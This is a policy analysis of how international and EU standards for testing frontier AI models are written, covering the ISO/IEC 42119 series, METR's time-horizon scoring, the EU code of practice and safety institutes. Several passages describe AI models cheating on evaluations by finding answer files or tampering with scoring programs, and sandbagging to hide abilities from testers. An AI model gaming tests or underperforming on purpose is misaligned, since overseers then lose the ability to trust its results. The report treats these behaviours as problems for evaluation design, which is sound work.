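EN 18286 requires companies to test each high-risk AI system they sell in Europe, but a testing requirement has little effect until someone specifies the test. For frontier AI, the people who design the test can largely determine whether a model passes. Most of them work outside the formal standards bodies, at government institutes, non-profits and AI companies.

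### The parts of an evaluation standard

A committee that wants a standard test of whether a model can break into a company's computer network would have to settle at least six things.

| Part | What the committee has to decide |
|---|---|
| Subject | Whether the model only has to get in, or also steal data without setting off an alarm |
| Prompts and equipment | Which instructions and tools the model gets, how many attempts, and whether its safeguards are on |
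| Scoring | Whether partial success counts, and what to do about cheating |
| Threshold | The success rate at which the developer has to act |
| Testers | Whether the developer may test its own model, or only a government institute or accredited laboratory |
| Reporting | Which settings, failures and numbers of runs the tester must disclose |

The number of attempts a standard allows can by itself reverse a test's result. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts may look fairly harmless if it is tested only once. But a real attacker can keep trying, and with ten independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

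Test results also depend on whether the model's safeguards are on. Most companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what gets through. Testing with these safeguards on measures the product that customers receive, while testing with them off measures what a thief could do with a stolen copy. If the standard doesn't specify which version to test, a developer can choose the one that gives the better result.

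Reporting rules determine how much a reader can learn from a good result. A developer might truthfully announce that its model never broke into the network. If the developer ran the test ten times, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures in a row, the upper limit falls to about 3%.

Developers who test their own models know them best but have an interest in the results. An outside tester needs access to the model before release, computing power and specialists, which few governments have. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme assessed 24 countries' preparations for frontier AI risks, using public information up to August 2026. They found that most of the countries were relatively well prepared institutionally but weaker in technical safety and evaluation.

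### One model, several results

METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures a model's "time horizon". It gives the model software tasks that skilled people have already timed and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a skilled person needs for it, and k sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

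In June 2026 METR published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. A model might cheat by finding a file with the answers or tampering with the program that scores it.

A made-up case shows how the scoring rule can matter this much. Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times. It succeeds four times without cheating, fails three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model therefore clears the 50% mark unless cheating counts as failure.

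There are reasonable arguments for each rule. Cheating doesn't show that a model can do the task, but defeating the scoring program is an ability that a safety tester would want to know about. METR did not consider its June figures robust, and it regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Even so, if a law imposed extra duties on models with a horizon above 40 hours, a scoring rule that few legislators would read would determine whether the law covered GPT-5.6 Sol.

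ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows the effect of equipment on test results. It consists of game-like environments without instructions. Players have to work out the rules by trying things, and people can solve every environment. To play, a model needs a "harness", software that shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves.

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that doesn't favour any company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the information the model keeps in view. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies. But in tests for dangerous capabilities, the higher score would be more useful, because an attacker would use whatever software worked best.

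### The formal standards

SC 42's main work on testing is the ISO/IEC 42119 series. The table gives the latest reported status of four of its parts and three related texts. "TS" means technical specification. The fourth column has gaps because ISO keeps proposers' names private.

| Text | Subject | Status | Proposer or lead | Dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Applying software-testing methods to AI | Published November 2025 | Not public | No, general methods |
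| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Final draft, 2026 | Not public | No, general methods |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Approved project, August 2026 | Not public | Possible, but not specified |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Testing text-based generative AI | Proposal, April 2026 | Singapore | Includes safety, but the focus is quality |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Performance of AI that sorts items into categories | Published 2022, successor under way | China | No |
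| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Managing generative AI risks | Committee draft, May 2026 | China | Treats them as risks, without a test |
| ITU-T F.748.44 | Benchmarks for foundation models | Adopted March 2025 | China | Unclear |

ISO/IEC's foundational standard on testing AI, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), applies ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an established series of software-testing standards, to AI systems. Testers choose techniques based on a system's risks. The older standards suit programs with a known correct output, such as tax calculators, but are harder to apply to chatbots, which can give many acceptable answers to the same question.

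Part 3 covers ways to check a system, including simulation and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as intended. Nobody can yet prove much about the behaviour of an entire frontier model, so anyone testing one will mostly have to rely on simulation and ordinary tests.

Part 7 covers red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave, and is closer to what safety researchers do. According to *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), the text will define terms, help testers identify risks and routes of attack, and explain how to plan and run the exercise. A tester could use the same procedure to check whether a system gives advice on making weapons or tells offensive jokes. SC 42 is writing it with JTC 1's subcommittee on software engineering. The project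 began in April 2025, and 16 months later DIN still listed it as an approved project that had not reached the committee draft stage.

Singapore announced its proposal for Part 8 on 20 April 2026, the first day of an SC 42 plenary it was hosting, according to InDiplomacy (2026). More than 250 experts came to the meeting, the committee's first in an ASEAN country. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* gives the scope as the assessment of quality, "which encompasses safety", using methods such as red teaming. The text will build on Part 7, so delays to Part 7 could delay it too.

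Part 8 is also narrow, covering only systems that take text and produce text. Many of the most worrying tests of frontier models involve agents that run programs, browse the web and use passwords. A model could do well under Part 8 and still be dangerous when connected to a company's network.

Singapore's standard for testing generative AI was only a proposal when SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* called it the first international standard of its kind, and ITU had adopted F.748.44 a year earlier. The proposal is not clearly an achievement for ASEAN, since Singapore seems to have acted through its own agencies and the press reports mention no common ASEAN position.

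ITU's work on testing goes beyond F.748.44. *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025), an ITU report, says that ITU held two workshops on trustworthy AI testing at its July 2025 summit and launched a database of AI standards there. The database includes texts from ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and IETF. It should make duplicate standards easier to find, but it doesn't give anyone the power to choose between them.

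China is building its own national system. In December 2025 it published GB/T 45288, a three-part standard on large models, with one part on test measures and methods. SESEC reports that Siemens was the only foreign company to help develop the first two parts. A Chinese official told the same meeting that China had relied on foreign testing methods and was moving to a "closed-loop" system in which chips, models and tests all come from China. If China succeeds, its experts may have less need for a common international test, though they could still promote their own abroad.

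The word "safety" can also mean different things in different countries. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes another group of Chinese national standards, on the safety and security of generative AI. It concludes that they reflect leaders' concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable, and that they set strict rules for labelling and sampling training data and outputs. Two countries could therefore both report that a model passed a safety test when one tested for political content and the other for help with hacking.

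None of the texts in the table appears to contain a test for a specific dangerous capability. Committees have good reason to be careful about publishing such tests. Questions about making a biological weapon could help someone make one, and developers could train their models on the questions. A standard could instead set the procedure, scoring and reporting rules, and leave the questions to testers who keep them secret.

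### China's proposal on generative AI risks

According to Global Times, SAMR announced at a press conference on 24 November 2026 that China and "multiple countries" had jointly prepared the guideline on generative AI risks that it calls the first international proposal in the area. The guideline's title, as given in *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式 AI 治理国际标准提案* by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, matches that of ISO/IEC TS 25568, a Chinese-led project in SC 42.

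China's national standards body, SAC, drafted the proposal in April 2024. SAC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) lists Qing An of Alibaba as project leader and proposes assigning the work to WG 3, SC 42's group on trustworthiness. The committee put the project to a vote from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025. An remained project leader, but ISO/IEC's ballot form of the same title (2024) listed SC 42 as the proposer. The members had probably agreed to take up the Chinese idea before the ballot.

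The two forms and the two press reports don't name any co-sponsoring country. Other countries must at least have nominated experts, since the project went ahead, but that is a much smaller commitment than writing a proposal together. At the same press conference, SAMR was more specific about a standard on AI in smart cities, for which it claimed experts from 16 countries.

The planned text identifies sources of risk in generative AI, the people each risk affects, and ways to analyse and control it. According to both forms, ISO/IEC 23894 doesn't cover the sources of risk specific to generative AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 lacks controls for them. The forms list about nine concerns, including false answers, leaks of private information, copyright infringement and attacks through prompts. They also mention that easier access to knowledge could help malicious users without specialist training, for example,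 with malware or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The guideline would not test for any of these abilities. The forms also do not mention models that deceive their developers or resist being shut down. An earlier Chinese-led SC 42 specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, covers the related subject of whether people can control automated AI systems.

The most consequential part may be who is held responsible. According to the forms, it is inefficient to make someone responsible for a risk at a stage they cannot control. This seems sensible, but could favour companies such as Alibaba that release models for anyone to download and modify. If another company removes a model's safeguards, the original developer could argue that it no longer controls the risk. European experts who want developers to remain responsible should read these clauses closely.

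The project has fallen behind its original timetable. SAC planned a committee draft for August 2025, but SESEC still described the text as an approved work item that December. DIN's project page, *Information technology*, listed it as a committee draft in May 2026. Publication was due in January 2027.

SAMR's claim to be first depends on what counts as an international standards proposal. In April 2024, the same month as SAC's form, the non-profit World Digital Technology Academy released two finished documents on testing the security of generative AI. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia*, researchers from Nvidia and other organisations wrote one, and employees of the Chinese company Ant wrote the other. The academy's documents don't have the formal standing of an ISO/IEC text, so SAMR may be right if it counts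 only proposals to recognised bodies.

### Government institutes and their joint tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is one of the most influential testers outside the formal standards bodies. Developers give it access to some models before release, and it tests them for abilities such as hacking and helping with chemical or biological weapons. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Other testers who use Inspect also adopt its way of organising tasks, tools and scores, even though no standards committee has voted on it.

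Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The Trump administration gave the centre its present name in June 2025 and told it to work with industry on voluntary standards and guard against foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. CAISI both tests models and defends American interests in standards. Its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek covered performance, cost, security and how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. American testers, like Chinese ones, sometimes treat political content as part of an evaluation.

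Ten members launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The EU is a member in its own right, unlike in ISO or ITU, and takes part through the Commission's AI Office. France is also a member, so Europe has more than one representative. The founders included one African country, Kenya, and one ASEAN country, Singapore, but not China.

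The network runs joint tests mainly to improve testing methods. In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, made-up answers and ability in several languages. The next round compared safety across ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. A third, in 2025, tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber attacks. Singapore and Britain led different parts of that round.

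These exercises expose disagreements that a written standard can hide. Two institutes may agree to test whether a model refuses a harmful request, then find that their judges disagree about an answer that begins with a refusal but goes on to give half the instructions. Translation adds problems, since a request that sounds threatening in English may sound harmless in another language. A few specialists in the network can settle such points in months. But the network has no procedure for national votes or public comments, and countries outside it have little say.

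Most of the world is outside it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence. For risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want dangerous capabilities tested before a model's release, with thresholds set in advance. Although their report comes from a China-based organisation, this is similar to what the British institute and leading Western developers say they want. It may be easier to agree on the aim than on who runs the tests.

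### What the developers decide for themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run most of the tests on their own models and decide which results to publish. Each has its own safety framework, with thresholds that trigger stronger precautions. OpenAI's, for example, has "High" and "Critical" levels. A "High" model could make existing ways to cause severe harm easier, while a "Critical" one could create new ways. The other companies use different categories, so readers can't compare the results directly.

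Independent testers such as METR provide some check on AI companies, but they usually depend on those companies for early access to models and have no automatic role in SC 42. Still, METR's time horizon has become a common measure of AI progress, cited by companies and government institutes. If SC 42 wanted to standardise a measure of autonomy, METR's would be an obvious starting point, though SC 42 would also inherit its unsettled question about cheating.

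Developers' methods can spread in the same way. A committee that needs a test quickly will look for one that already works, and developers have run more tests than anyone else. The risk is that the committee also adopts their choices about equipment, scoring and thresholds before anyone outside the industry has examined them.

### How MLCommons benchmarks reached ISO/IEC texts

MLCommons, a US engineering consortium, has already brought its methods to SC 42. Its best-known benchmark, MLPerf, measures how fast computers train and run AI models. A newer one, AILuminate, tests how chatbots respond to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and weapons. MLCommons reports that Parts 2 and 3 of the 42119 series cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing.

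This did not require a vote. MLCommons describes itself as a technical contributor to SC 42's work, and it tells interested people to join through their national standards bodies. It had open, finished benchmarks when the drafters needed examples. It explains the references by saying that "standards are made by those in the room", but does not name the expert who suggested them.

A company can follow Part 2 without running MLPerf or AILuminate, because the text refers to them only as examples. MLCommons announced that both parts had reached the publication stage, but ANSI's online store lists a 2026 final draft of Part 3 numbered 3.2, which suggests a second version of that draft. The committee could therefore still have changed the reference in Part 3.

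MLCommons is now contributing to two texts that could matter more. One is Part 8, which Singapore proposed. The AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up to promote AI testing, agreed in 2024 to work with MLCommons on safety benchmarks, so the two had already cooperated before the plenary in Singapore. The other is ISO/IEC 42003, which will explain how to apply ISO/IEC 42001. MLCommons wants 42003 to recommend benchmarks throughout a system's life, including after release. Auditors who certify companies against 42001 might then expect benchmark results, even if that standard doesn't require them.

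MLCommons argues that open benchmarks let a start-up use the same tests as a large company without paying for a licence. That is an advantage over a developer's private test, but someone still has to choose the hazards and the passing grade. MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark grades a chatbot partly by comparing it with reference models, and "Good" means it gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as they do. If the reference models improve, the same chatbot can get a worse grade without changing. MLCommons can update the benchmark at any time, but a standard that cites an old version may not be reviewed for up to five years.

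## How a bloc could shape frontier AI testing standards

No international standard published so far appears to specify how developers should test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The EU has gone furthest towards filling this gap, with a voluntary code of practice that most of the relevant developers have signed. A bloc that wants to influence future rules could work through that code, request a European standard, propose a text in SC 42, or agree on a testing method among government safety institutes and later submit it to a standards body.

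### What EU law requires of the most advanced models

The EU AI Act regulates AI models separately from the systems that companies build with them. Nannini and colleagues explain that if a company builds a recruitment agent on another developer's model, the company must follow the rules for high-risk systems and the developer must follow those for general-purpose models. The strictest model rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act ties to the most advanced models and to harm that could spread widely in the EU. A model normally falls under these rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations or if the Commission designates it.

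Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, require changes, and order a developer to restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

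The EU AI Act's *Article 92* also allows the Commission to test a model itself when a developer's information is insufficient, or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It may ask for source code and appoint outside experts. It must also adopt detailed rules for such evaluations, and MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* lists procedural rules for general-purpose models among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers kept for cases where dialogue fails. For now, developers are therefore likely to receive more requests for better documentation than inspections.

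The European Commission's standardisation request for the AI Act covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, November 2025) reported that the Commission was delaying standards for general-purpose models to try out the code of practice first. It warned that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030.

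Sources disagree about how much protection the code gives in the meantime. CSET describes it as offering a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, reserves that benefit for harmonised standards, and the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission's reading is safer because the Commission enforces the rules. A developer that follows the code has a good argument that it complies, but regulators do not have to presume so.

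### Which testing choices the code already fixes

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers most of the choices involved in writing an evaluation standard.

| Choice | What the code requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation | Which tests to run |
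| Prompts and equipment | Match the skill of likely attackers and the tools that real users will have | How many attempts to allow |
| Safeguards | Give testers the version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate | When that access is appropriate |
| Time | Allow enough time, with 20 working days or more suiting most tests | Exact length |
| Threshold | Define measurable risk levels and add a safety margin | Where to set the levels |
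| Testers | Use qualified outside evaluators as well as the developer's own, with two exceptions | Which evaluators to choose |
| Reporting | Describe the tasks, scoring and equipment, and supply at least five random samples from each relevant test | How to count cheating |

The open choices, such as how many attempts a model gets at each task, affect whether developers' results can be compared. Some developers report "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a review of eight developers, found such results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Extra attempts raise a model's score, so readers need to know how many were allowed before comparing it with another developer's.

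The code also asks developers to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by "sandbagging", or doing badly on purpose to hide an ability. It has no rule for the opposite case, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. The random samples may not expose such cheating either. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, there is a 59% chance that five random samples would include none of those runs. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for more samples, but it would first need a reason to suspect something.

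The code's requirement for outside testing became less strict during drafting. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing" before release. In the final code, a developer can skip outside testing if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through it. A developer can also proceed without outside testers if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

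### Four routes to a new rule

The table separates what already exists from what a bloc could expect if it started work in December 2026. All the dates are projections.

| Route | What exists | Earliest new text | Effect in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office guidance or a revised code | Code published in July 2025 | 2027 | Voluntary, but the AI Office uses the code when it assesses compliance |
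| Method agreed among safety institutes, then adopted by SC 42 | Joint tests and a first statement of agreed practices | Second half of 2028 | Developers may be able to rely on it under the code |
| New ISO/IEC project | General texts on testing | Mid-2028 to the end of 2029 | Same as above |
| European harmonised standard | No request for these models | 2030 | Presumption of conformity |

Guidance is quickest because no national body has to vote on it. The code itself took nine months to write. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting asked the AI Office to add guidance as developments require. They assumed only 5 to 15 companies would be covered, so the office can consult all of them, which an ISO committee could not do. However, Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office had still published no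 guidance specifically on AI agents by early 2026.

ITU says an ISO/IEC project usually takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication. A European standard would probably take longer. The European Ombudsman dates the original AI standardisation request to 22 May 2023, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) records that EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026, almost 38 months later. At the same pace, a request made in December 2026 would produce a standard in February 2030, which fits Bertuzzi's warning. EN 18286 was the first of its group to be finished, so a contested text on frontier testing could take even longer.

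An ISO/IEC text could be useful in Europe well before then. Under the code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. A reporting standard from SC 42 could therefore help a developer satisfy the AI Office without JTC 21 having to adopt it. This would also avoid the copyright dispute over ISO texts. Regions without an AI law could cite the same standard in contracts or public tenders.

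### Three models for involving the safety institutes

Kristina Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that could write frontier safety standards with help from their AI safety institutes. The first is the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a statement on AI safety from a May 2024 summit: the EU, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The second is either those signatories plus China, or only China and the United States. The third is the full membership of SC 42.

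| Group | Speed and ability to revise | Legitimacy | Technical expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| United States and China, with or without the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response plans |
| SC 42's members | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

A small group of similar countries can agree quickly, but the countries it leaves out may reject the result. A large committee takes longer to agree, but its standards are more likely to be accepted. Fort's ratings are judgements rather than measurements. One of the examples, interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), is odd because Fort notes that NIST lists it among the topics that need more basic research before anyone can standardise them.

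Fort expected the Seoul group's members to share enough values to agree on safety thresholds. Washington has since instructed the US institute, now called CAISI, to guard against foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome, so a common threshold looks unlikely. Agreement on methods looks more feasible. According to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the institutes' network published areas of consensus on automated evaluations in February 2026, after it had dropped "safety" from its name. CAISI also launched a standards initiative for AI agents that month. The network has nearly the same members as Fort's group, but it also includes Kenya, and Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

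The prospects that the United States and China will agree on a text are mixed. Fort saw American suspicion of China's role in standards as the main barrier, and the 2025 AI Action Plan has since directed officials to counter Chinese influence in standards bodies. But China had no formal safety institute when Fort wrote, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has now helped write a report with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge. The report, by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme, calls for coordinated incident reporting and joint responses. This is close to the standard Fort thought this group could manage.

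SC 42 has become more representative, growing from 39 participating members in Fort's count to 49 by September 2025. Its expertise may also be better than its rating, because a national body can nominate someone from its safety institute to a working group. Singapore, which has an institute, has already proposed a standard for testing generative AI. The committee is still slow, though, as its progress on red teaming shows.

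Fort also suggests using both groups, with the institutes writing a text and then submitting it to SC 42. ISO's new process for adopting finished documents makes this easier. The network published its first areas of consensus 15 months after its launch. If a reporting method took as long, it would be ready in March 2028, and SC 42 could publish it between July and the end of that year. This would save little time over a quick ISO/IEC project, but the institutes could start using the method in March.

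### A worked proposal on test reports

Suppose EU governments want every report of a frontier model test to state the number of attempts per task, the tools the model could use, and how the tester counted runs in which the model cheated. Their draft standard would not set a pass mark. Testers would report two results, one counting those runs as failures and one counting them as successes, so that readers could use whichever suits their purpose.

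The governments could ask the AI Office to issue guidance on what a developer's report must contain. The code already requires developers to describe how they scored and set up each test, so the guidance would only have to explain that this includes attempts, tools and cheating. The most useful allies would be independent testers and the developers that already publish these details. METR (2025) has released a free template for companies that follow the code. The template has a section on standards for model evaluations, and METR could add the three items there.

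Developers might object that they signed the code but never agreed to the additions. This would be a fair complaint about a new kind of test, but it is weaker here because a score means little without the number of attempts. Developers might also argue that testers can't reliably detect cheating. To address this, testers could be asked to report how they looked for cheating and how many runs seemed suspicious, without having to be certain.

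If the AI Office took as long as the drafters of the code, the guidance would appear in September 2027, though a short note could come sooner. The office has to keep developers' reports confidential, so regulators in Nairobi or Jakarta would not see the new figures unless the developers chose to publish them.

To work through SC 42, the governments would have to persuade national standards bodies to propose a technical specification. The proposal would need 33 votes if all 49 participating members vote. If the EU has 13 votes, and the eight other countries in the institutes' network are all participating members and support the proposal, it would get 21 votes and still need 12 more.

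Many of those votes would have to come from countries such as Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. They have good reason to agree, since most of them buy frontier models from abroad and cannot repeat the developer's tests. A reporting duty would give them better information at almost no cost. The EU should ask one of them to co-lead the project.

The United States might object that the text would export the AI Act, and American companies could resist the extra disclosure. The EU's best reply is that the text does not limit what a model may do and would make American models easier to compare with Chinese ones. Other delegations might complain about the burden on small firms that test simple software. The proposers could avoid this by limiting the text to tests that support safety claims about general-purpose models.

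Some members would ask why SC 42 needs a separate document when it is already working on red teaming and generative AI testing. The EU could accept this objection and submit its three items as comments on the red teaming draft. That project began in April 2025, so it would finish around April 2028 if it took 36 months. The EU's items would be published sooner than through most new projects, and it would not need 33 votes to start, but the existing working group could reject the comments.

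A new project would go to a 12-week ballot, with a result in March 2027 at the earliest. At ITU's usual pace, publication would follow between mid-2028 and the end of 2029. EU governments can use both routes at once. If the AI Office adopted the three items in 2027, European experts could bring a year of real reports to SC 42 and show which parts developers had found hard to follow. The UK government set a precedent with its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which it designed from the start as the basis for an ETSI standard.

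### What would still be useful in 2029

A standard that takes up to three years to write has to cover models that nobody has built yet. Requirements to report attempts, tools and cheating should still apply to those models, because they are relevant to any test that gives a model a task. Definitions can also last if they describe an effect. A standard that defined cheating as "opening the answer file" would miss new ways of cheating, whereas "obtaining a passing score without doing the task as set" would probably cover them.

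Benchmarks become outdated much faster. Once most models solve every task in a benchmark, its scores no longer show which is more capable, and METR's current tasks already give unreliable results for the strongest models. A standard could set rules for choosing and retiring benchmarks and leave the current list to a body that can update it every few months. The code takes a similar approach by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods without naming them. This keeps the text current, but a developer and a regulator may disagree about which methods qualify.

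Numerical thresholds have the same weakness. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate models above a certain amount of training computation. The proposed limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires. One proposal cited in the paper would revise the limit as often as every couple of months. At that rate, a standard that took 18 months to write would miss about nine revisions.

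Thresholds based on test results avoid that problem but are hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering biology questions correctly, for example, does not prove that a model could help a novice make a weapon. They also quote the UK institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A bloc that wants a pass mark should therefore put it in a law or guidance that it can change quickly, and use the international standard to make the measurements comparable.

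### Obstacles and possible replies

Most blocs have few people who have tested a frontier model. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme found relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards in about two-thirds of the 24 countries it assessed, but fewer than 40% had such arrangements for red teaming and similar tests. Many delegations could therefore send someone who knows the procedures well but has never run an evaluation. European funding helps only a little. StandICT.eu has given more than 900 experts over €7 million in total, according to the Commission, or about €8,000 each.

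The AI Office has a similar shortage. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can fill some of the gap with outside experts. Smaller blocs could pool their specialists or support one regional testing centre, though it would take years to match the experience of METR or the British institute.

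Testers also need access to the models, which developers control. The EU is unusual in being able to demand access by law, whereas an African or ASEAN testing centre would have to ask. The code may help such centres indirectly, because it requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to models on the market, including versions with fewer safeguards. Evaluators must meet conditions on expertise, security and confidentiality, but not nationality. Developers choose whom to accept, but they must publish their selection criteria and normally cannot delay an evaluator's findings by more than 30 working days.

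Secrecy is harder to overcome, because governments classify some knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons, and a committee of 49 countries will never see the real test questions. The code permits "proxy evaluations", which test a related skill with harmless material. For instance, a tester could ask a model to plan a difficult but safe laboratory procedure. The committee could examine the proxy openly, but it would have to trust a government's assurance that success on the proxy predicts success on the real task.

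Consensus may also weaken the text. A group that includes the United States, China and the EU could end up with a standard that only recommends disclosure. Proposing a short list of facts to report would give opponents less to bargain away than proposing a complete testing regime. The EU could also accept a modest international text that explicitly sets only a minimum and lets governments ask for more. The AI Office could then demand fuller reports in Europe while developers used the same basic format everywhere.
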